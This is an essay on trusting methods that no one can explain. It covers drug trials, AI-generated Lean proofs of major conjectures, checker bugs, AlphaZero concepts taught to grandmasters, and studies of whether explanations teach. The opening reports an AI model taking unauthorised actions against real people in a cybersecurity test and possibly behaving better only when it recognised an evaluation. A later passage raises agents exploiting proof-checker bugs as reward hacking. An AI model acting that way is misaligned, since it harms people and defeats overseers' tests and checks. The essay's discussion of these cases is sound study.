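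In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during a cybersecurity test (AISI, 2026). Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated. More clean results from similar tests would not show which explanation is right, because we would expect them under either one. Unannounced random reviews of real work, like those Christiano proposes, would be better evidence.

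### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers a strong argument for trusting a method because of its results, even when no one can explain how it works. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate how it works. If doctors had refused to use such drugs until someone could explain them, many patients would have gone untreated.

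Regulators now rely on controlled trials, staged use and monitoring after approval. In a controlled trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and a placebo or another treatment to others, usually at random, to separate the drug's effects from what would have happened anyway. Staged use starts with very few people. *Angiopoietin-like 3-derivative LNA043 for cartilage regeneration in osteoarthritis* describes a trial in which each early group had three patients on the drug. A side effect that affects 34% of people would have about a 70% chance of appearing at least once in such a group, so this stage can reveal only common harms, but it exposes few people to them.

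Rarer harms show up only when many more people take the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, after its approval. If none had liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would be 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 cases in such a group, so they also followed patients who had not received the drug to see whether methoxyflurane raised the rate.

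These safeguards carry over well when people can separate the method from the AI system that found it. If an AI system designs a drug or a new kind of battery, researchers can test it as they would test one designed by a person. A drug can't behave differently because it is being tested, and its molecule stays the same after approval. The AI might still have designed the drug to do well on whatever the trial measures, so the trial has to measure what patients care about. A mathematical proof doesn't need a track record, because a computer can check every step.

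They carry over less well when the method is the system's own continuing behaviour, such as how an AI manages a company's investments. Doctors often keep patients from knowing who received the drug, because that knowledge could affect the results. Testers would have to keep an AI system from knowing it was in a trial, and the AISI result suggests that this is becoming difficult.

Staged use still limits the damage while people learn, as long as they can undo what the system does. But a rare side effect usually harms patients one at a time, while copies of an AI system share the same flaws and can all fail at once. Every copy of that KataGo network was vulnerable to the cyclic attack when someone discovered it.

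Monitoring after approval also depends on the system staying the same. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on one version of KataGo often failed against a much earlier version, and vice versa, so the versions had different weaknesses. A developer that replaces its model every few months starts a new record each time and may never observe one version long enough to detect rare or delayed harms.

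None of the three safeguards helps much with a decision that people can make only once. If an AI system recommends an unfamiliar strategy for ending a war, people can't compare it with a control group, try it on a small scale first, or apply what they learn from its failure to later cases.

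## Machine-checked proofs that few people understand

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and computers confirmed some of the proofs before anyone could follow them. Mathematicians did not need a track record to be sure that the methods in these checked proofs worked, even though they did not know why they worked.

### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

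Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check it. Its users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. Every proof, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, has to pass the kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. According to Breitner (2026) in *Riemann con leche*, the kernel is the component that users have to trust.

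Even a small program can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, so it could accept a contradiction. An independently written checker, nanoda, should have caught this, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the false proof passed both checkers. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the report. The false proof resembled a reward hack. Breitner writes that some people worried AI agents might look for such bugs instead of writing the proofs they were asked for, but he had not seen an agent try this unless told to.

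Lean now comes with several more checkers. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude also proved that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Separately written checkers are fairly independent, unlike Go engines, which share a weakness apparently because they learned in similar ways. But one checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

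A checker cannot determine whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose someone proves a claim about every number that is greater than 3 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the claim is true and the checker accepts the proof, but the claim gives no information about any number. A mistake in a definition can make a theorem empty in the same way and be much harder to see.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends four checks on AI-written Lean code. The theorem as written in Lean should mean the same as the claim in ordinary mathematical language, Lean should run the file without errors, the file should really contain a proof of that theorem, and the proof should not depend on a kernel bug. Software can help with the last three, but the first needs a person who knows both Lean and the subject. By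 October 2026, OpenAI had released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and Buzzard noted that nobody had systematically run these checks on them. Three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Someone who studies the written proof is therefore not reading the argument that the computer checked.

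### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians use this function to study how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

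Two short files contain the whole statement of the theorem, and the other 175,185 files contain the proof, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to that definition. Dozens of people had compiled the code.

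Individual mathematicians also ran checks. Sutherland found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that nanoda accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

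On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in the argument. After months, nobody could be sure that Masullo's argument was right, even though he had written it for people to read, while Alpöge's unreadable argument took about a day to confirm.

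Understanding the argument will take much longer. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day. Alpöge himself had not yet mastered some of the mathematics that Claude contributed.

Rubinstein began a readable guide at once, with help from three AI systems. The first version had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the end of the proof and see where the difficult parts are, but for now has to rely on Lean's check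 of those parts.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, each product comes from picking one entry from each row, without using any column twice, and multiplying the entries. The permanent is the sum of all the possible products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

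That small difference greatly changes how many steps the best known methods take. People know how to compute the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*. This conjecture, called VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that proving VP ≠ VNP wouldn't settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can use shortcuts other than arithmetic.

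*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that the company's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later, and *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) puts it at about 440,000 lines of Lean. No mathematician had worked through Anthropic's proof when the company released it.

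The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives both bounds in Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's paper proves that, for large *n*, the permanent needs at least

exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))

steps, where *c* is a positive constant. On the right-hand side, the exponent grows with *n*, so the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, though it remains far below 2ⁿ. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker.

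A day after the release, Aaronson wrote that he understood little of either proof. He could describe an outline, in which both seemed to compress the computation somehow and then use diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He could see how this might avoid one known obstacle to such proofs, but could not yet explain how it avoided another. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) relays comments from *New Scientist*. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the result went far beyond existing techniques, and that mathematicians still had to work out how widely its tools would apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P ≠ NP would need new methods.

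The proof that VP ≠ VNP raised Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%. He can't tell from the truth of VP ≠ VNP alone whether the same argument would work for a related problem. Someone would first have to know which features of the problem the argument depends on.

The following day, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that understanding the new proofs might take years, but that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. He needs this deference, which is based on a track record, only for proofs without Lean code, because anyone can repeat the check on a proof that has it. The three retracted papers show that such deference can be mistaken.

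### From a correct proof to an understood one

The Unique Games Conjecture is an example of how specialists come to understand an AI proof. It is about systems of equations of the form *xᵢ* − *xⱼ* = *bᵢⱼ*, in which only the remainders after division by a large prime matter. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, even finding a choice that satisfies 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that most experts believe have no fast solution. If the conjecture is true, many other optimization problems are also hard to solve even approximately.

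OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, describes how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, tried to understand it. She had worked on the problem since about 2009, but on the first evening she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, and its central construction struck her as "alien craziness". She asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for the construction's basic properties, and it pieced them together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

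Moshkovitz then spent several weeks studying the proof with Astra and other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she had given two talks on it, and she announced a third that would offer her "mental map" of the proof. She had identified the main innovation as a new code, which she called "Hadamard with a noise test", and could say where it fitted into the argument and sketch why it worked. She also picked out two ingredients that might be useful elsewhere: a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one, and a way of bounding a probability.

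The Lean certificate, available from the first day, contained none of this, but it gave the specialists good reason to think the proof was worth weeks of study.

People did this work before publication for a paper posted on 23 November, in which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem. The problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier methods either used randomness or took very slightly longer, and finding one that did neither had been an open problem for decades.

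Khanna and his co-authors wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They had carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Lean could have done the verification, but not all of the simplifying and clarifying. To simplify a proof for readers, an author has to know which steps matter, and to clarify it, what readers would find puzzling. An AI system can help with both, as Astra helped Moshkovitz. But a shorter proof is not always clearer. By 25 November the Riemann proof had a shortened Lean version, but Rubinstein's guide to the original was still unfinished.

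Anthropic had handled another result in a similar way in October. One of its models supplied the crucial idea for faster algorithms for two classic problems, and the company paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write up and announce a version that people could follow. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches. Mathematicians race one another to explain the raw proofs that OpenAI publishes, and may get little credit for it. Anthropic chooses who will write a result up, which means a private company decides which mathematicians speak for its AI.

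### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's answer

Mathematicians argued about proofs they couldn't follow long before AI systems wrote any. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They found a set of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any smallest counterexample. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that a smallest counterexample could not contain any of them, so no counterexample exists.

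The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the proof of the four colour theorem, so belief in it rested partly on an experiment with a computer. He thought that accepting it meant changing what mathematicians meant by a proof. Some critics doubted the computer's work, and others were disappointed that the proof gave no simple reason why four colours were enough. Georges Gonthier addressed the doubts about the computer's work in 2005, when he completed a version that a proof checker verified, but the proof still depended on hundreds of separate cases and offered no simple reason.

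In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with whether the theorem was true. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result. He held that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way to do this.

Thurston based this partly on his own career. Early on, he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He thought this was partly because he had written up his results in a formidable style that made it hard for others to start learning the subject. He had assumed they wanted powerful theorems to apply, but they also wanted to understand the subject themselves. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional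 spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many others proved results of their own.

Thurston's experience suggests that large numbers of correct but unreadable proofs could discourage the people who would have developed the ideas further. But a theorem whose proof nobody understands can still be very useful. Many earlier papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption, whether or not the mathematicians who proved them ever understand Alpöge's proof.

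Mathematicians used to understand a proof before it was formalized. Specialists had studied the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades before Claude formalized it in Lean in 11 days. Buzzard had a grant to formalize the theorem himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he still has to build a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will do it for him.

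### What a checker can do for other methods

Computer programs are the closest parallel outside mathematics, because programmers can sometimes state exactly what a program should do. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. The obstacle used to be the time it took to write proofs. The engineers who built seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program. AI systems can now do much of that work, so an overseer could accept a program she doesn't understand after reading only the statement of what it does.

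Often nobody has written that statement. Python is one of the most widely used programming languages, but Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, note that it has no precise definition. In practice, "Python" means whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy parts of CPython into Lean, and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything. The proofs helped find 418 bugs, about 55 of which can crash CPython or corrupt its memory. But the proofs are about the copies, and only the tests show that the copies behave like CPython.

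A patient's recovery or a fair policy is even harder to state formally. If the designers use a measurable substitute, a checker can guarantee only the substitute. An AI system could prove that a trading strategy meets every written limit on losses even if the strategy makes its money by deceiving customers.

A proof also differs from most methods in that its steps only support the conclusion, so a strange lemma cannot hurt anyone. A strange step in running a company or a power grid affects people while the method is being carried out, and a proof that the method reaches its goal covers those effects only if someone has included them in the statement being proved.

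Using a mathematical result can have side effects too. Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break encryption that people rely on today. Lean could confirm that such an algorithm is correct and fast, but its owners would still have to decide whether to publish it before people replace the encryption.

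## Teaching grandmasters concepts found inside AlphaZero

Dana Moshkovitz could study the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture because OpenAI's model had written a paper about it, although the paper was almost unreadable. Chess engines, by contrast, output only a move, an evaluation and the lines they searched. Any general idea behind a move exists only as numbers inside a neural network. People who study engine games describe them with the chess ideas they already have, so they may overlook ideas they have no word for.

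In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the neural network of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind trained to play chess purely by self-play. They kept the concepts that human games seemed to lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

### Human ideas in a network that never saw a human game

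In an earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess concepts in the network. They recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next when the network processes a position, and tested whether a weighted sum of those numbers could predict concepts such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. The weighted sums predicted many concepts at least in part, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In many cases, the activations held little information about the concept until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, and then the amount increased quickly.

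This shows that the information is in the network, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. Some of the information became harder to recover late in training, including the scores that Stockfish 8, an older engine, gives for threats and for material (the total value of each side's pieces). AlphaZero may have replaced these with better concepts of its own. McGrath and colleagues' method could not find such concepts, because a researcher has to define a concept before looking for it.

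### Finding a concept that nobody has named

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation. The weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a position shows the concept. They accept that this approach will miss any concept the network stores in a more complicated way.

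Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's preferences. Its search examines many lines of play and favours one of them. If there is a plan behind that choice, some score should be higher along the favoured line than along a worse one. To find the weights, they solve this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for all *t* ≤ *T*.

Here *v* is the list of weights for one layer of the network, and *T* is the length of the lines. *z*ₜ⁺ lists that layer's activations after *t* moves of the favoured line, and *z*ₜ⁻ lists them for the worse line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small sets most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few activations.

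Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the favoured line and 2, 1 and 3 in the worse one. The first can't help tell the lines apart because it is the same in both. The second is 4 higher in the favoured line, and the third is 2 lower. If the two scores have to differ by at least 1, the smallest solution gives the second activation a weight of 0.25 and the others zero. All-zero weights also satisfy the formula as written, so in practice a solver needs a minimum difference between the scores as a constraint.

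A real layer can have 16,384 activations, so a single pair of lines leaves many possible directions. The researchers narrowed them down by adding other poor lines that branched off from the favoured one at later moves. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also reversed the inequality to look for plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

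### Keeping concepts that are teachable and new

The researchers focused on two layers of the network where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games. They ran positions from both sets of games through the network and counted the independent directions among the activations. In one of these layers they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. The same count applied to the positions alone showed no more variety in AlphaZero's games (728) than in the grandmasters' (730). The extra directions in the layer are only weak evidence of extra knowledge, because a direction can be present without being useful to anyone.

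The researchers then picked positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Because both versions were so strong, the differences between them likely reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training.

Many of the directions applied only to the position they came from. To remove these, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities, and trained a student network on some of them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than one prototype in five. If a concept was teachable, training on some of its prototypes would make the student agree with the teacher more often on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

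Students that trained on prototypes learned more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes achieved as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The prototypes may have been more instructive positions in general.

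The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers approximated each concept's direction twice, once from the main patterns in the activations for human games and once from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of every 1,000 passed both filters.

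A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but grandmasters may already know the idea and rarely use it, perhaps because it looks too risky. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any description of a new concept will resemble old concepts, because people have to use existing words. They think the new part may be how familiar ideas combine in particular kinds of position.

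### The study with four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, a former world champion, already knew AlphaZero well because he had co-authored McGrath and colleagues' paper.

Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, the player chose a move in each of four positions per concept and explained why. In the second phase, the player saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's moves and some lines from its search. The researchers did not explain the moves in words or label which positions shared a concept. The third phase tested the player on new positions for the same concepts. The researchers assigned positions to the first or third phase at random.

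The players worked at home, with about two hours for each test and one hour for studying the solutions, or roughly five minutes per position. Each player saw 24 to 31 different positions, or 36 to 48 puzzles counting the first set twice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player had chosen the move for the wrong reason.

| Player | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
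|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Schut and colleagues keep the scores anonymous, so readers can't tell which are Kramnik's. Overall, the players solved 25% of the positions before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

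The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". They found the positions very complicated. Even after seeing one solution, a player said the idea was hard to spot.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one of the published positions, White has a bishop to develop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can immediately attack it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black has made an extra pawn move.

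The extra move harms Black because it weakens the pawns that will shelter the king. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles behind those pawns, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4 so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

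Players usually value a queen at nine points and the knight and bishop White gets for it at six. White is still better because Black's king is exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. A player who knew this would know when the sacrifice fails as well as which move AlphaZero prefers.

The players had to work out for themselves what such positions have in common. In another position for this concept, White quietly moves the queen to d2 and, in one line, later sacrifices a pawn in front of White's own king to open the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by moving pieces to better squares, but they admit that the link between the examples may not be obvious. When they compared the concept's direction with those of human concepts, they found connections to gaining space and to recapturing pieces.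 The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four positions beforehand and two of four afterwards.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the grandmaster lacked a concept. Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king's shelter is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues accept. The post suggests that strong players often know the relevant idea but miss a critical move when they calculate, or struggle to weigh one idea against another. In this position, the player may have considered moving the bishop to g5 but missed the queen sacrifice four moves later. If so, the player needed AlphaZero's ability to calculate, which nobody can acquire by studying a dozen solutions for an hour. The improvement in the third phase would need a different explanation.

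### How far practice could explain the gains

Practice could easily explain the grandmasters' improvement, and the study had no control group to rule it out. Schut and colleagues had compared the student network with one trained on random positions, but they did nothing similar for the grandmasters. A second group of players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The researchers could also have tested each player on concepts that only the others had studied. Instead, they used the players' limited time to cover as many concepts as possible.

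The positions came from cases where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the natural move was often wrong. The players may have learned this general lesson about the puzzles and done better on the second test by looking longer at unnatural moves. They had missed three-quarters of the positions in the first test, so this habit would explain the whole gain if it let them solve about three in ten of those they would otherwise have missed.

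Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, which they call priming. They think it affects top players less than others, because top players routinely look for surprising moves. Requiring the reasoning to be right as well makes lucky guesses less likely to count. But a grandmaster who takes an unnatural move seriously can often find a good reason for it by calculation, without learning a new concept.

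Luck may have contributed too, for example if the second set of positions was easier. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. By the usual formula, such results have a standard error of at least 0.32, whatever the size of the individual gains. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven as the reported figures imply. One player accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers.

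The final test did not measure whether players had learned where a concept stops applying. Every position in it was an example of a concept they had just studied, so a player who overused such moves would not have lost points. A harder test would have mixed in positions like the one with the pawn still on h7, where the sacrifice fails. The test also used AlphaZero's choices as the correct answers, so if AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's, a player who absorbed it would have scored higher.

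The players' comments are some evidence that they understood the moves. One player explained that putting the queen on d2 keeps an enemy knight out of e4, protects a pawn and prepares the later pawn sacrifice. These are real reasons, but the player gave them while discussing a line AlphaZero had supplied.

The paper doesn't report whether the players later remembered anything or used the concepts in their own games. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and call for a larger study. They showed that four exceptional players agreed with AlphaZero more often after an hour with its solutions. The players probably learned something useful, but the study can't show whether they learned AlphaZero's concepts or got a better feel for its puzzles.

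### What researchers have done since

There appears to be no published replication with human players. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Schut and McGrath's work pioneering, but notes that few researchers have tried to use superhuman chess programs to teach people.

Other researchers have mostly developed the method for looking inside networks. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of good and bad lines of play to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, whose own code and games are private.

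Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. This fits the idea that strong networks move away from human concepts, as AlphaZero seemed to do late in training, but it does not show that people could learn whatever replaces them.

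Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A player who preferred the bishop on e3 could then find out what was wrong with that move. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes a model that teaches a superhuman chess concept in conversation, gives examples, and quizzes the learner to find gaps in their understanding. The learner would then have to say whether the concept applies in new positions, which would test their grasp of its limits as well as its uses.

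To become part of human chess, a concept also has to spread beyond the first people who learn it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) points out that people must be able to recognise a machine's strategy as better, learn it and pass it on. The grandmaster study tested only whether players could learn the concepts. Its researchers have published all the positions they used with the players, so another team could repeat that part of the experiment with a control group and then ask the players to teach someone else.

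## Testing whether verbal explanations produce understanding

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves received no verbal explanations and had to work out the ideas for themselves. Language models can now write explanations for almost any engine move. If these explanations helped readers understand the moves, people could approve many more unfamiliar methods because they understood them. Researchers have begun to test whether they do, and so far people's ratings of an explanation have been a poor guide to whether anyone learned from it.

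### What a sound test needs

Suppose a chess coach wants to know whether an explanation of an early pawn sacrifice has taught her students when to play it. She should give them a transfer test, in which they judge new positions without the explanation, including some where the sacrifice fails.

To test whether explaining a chess AI's sacrifice helps students understand it, a researcher needs a comparison group that sees the same positions and correct moves for the same length of time but gets no reasons. People learn a lot from examples alone, so only the difference between the two groups shows what the explanation added. A second test some weeks later would show whether the students retained what they learned. The researcher should also ask the students how well they think they understand the sacrifice and compare their answers with their scores.

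People can believe they understand something much better than they do. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because writing the explanations exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for the workings of devices than for facts, such as the capitals of countries, or procedures, such as how to bake biscuits.

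They suggested several causes. People can work out a good deal about a device by looking at it, and they mistake this for knowledge they already had. They may also know what a part is for and think they know how it works. Finally, people rarely have to explain how a zip works, so they seldom discover that they can't, whereas someone who has forgotten the name of a capital city finds out as soon as she tries to say it.

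A chess student reads about a pawn sacrifice with the board and the engine's main line in front of her. She learns that the sacrifice "exposes the king", which explains its purpose but not how the attack works. Unless someone tests her, she may not find out what she has missed until she is alone in a game.

### Michie's three levels of machine learning

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1988 that machine learning should be judged partly by whether people can learn from its results. He called learning weak if it only improves the system's own performance as it receives more data. Strong machine learning also expresses what the system has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning must also improve people's own performance. Researchers usually test for this by checking whether people who have studied the system's explanation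 do better on new cases, without help, than people who have studied only examples.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, point out that definitions of machine learning from the 1990s tended to drop comprehensibility and keep only accuracy, which was easier to measure. AlphaGo is a weak learner by Michie's standard, however well it plays. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, reach Michie's second level with a program that learns chess tactics as readable logical rules. They have not yet tested whether the rules improve anyone's play, and they note that researchers have paid much less attention to whether players understand such strategies than to how computers learn them.

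Muggleton and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the third level experimentally. Their program learned logical rules about relations from examples, and people classified new cases better when they had seen the rules along with the examples.

### Explanations that made players worse

An explanation can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

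*E* = *C*ₑₓ − *C*,

where *C*ₑₓ is the average score on new cases of people who studied the machine's explanation, and *C* is the average score of people who studied only the examples. The explanation is beneficial if *E* is positive and harmful if it is negative.

The experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, because most people already play the ordinary game well. In this version, the Island Game, players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A computer program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. To win in two, a player creates two threats to complete a set while the opponent has none. The opponent can block only one. To win in three, a player first makes a single threat that the opponent has to block, chosen so that the player's next move creates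 two.

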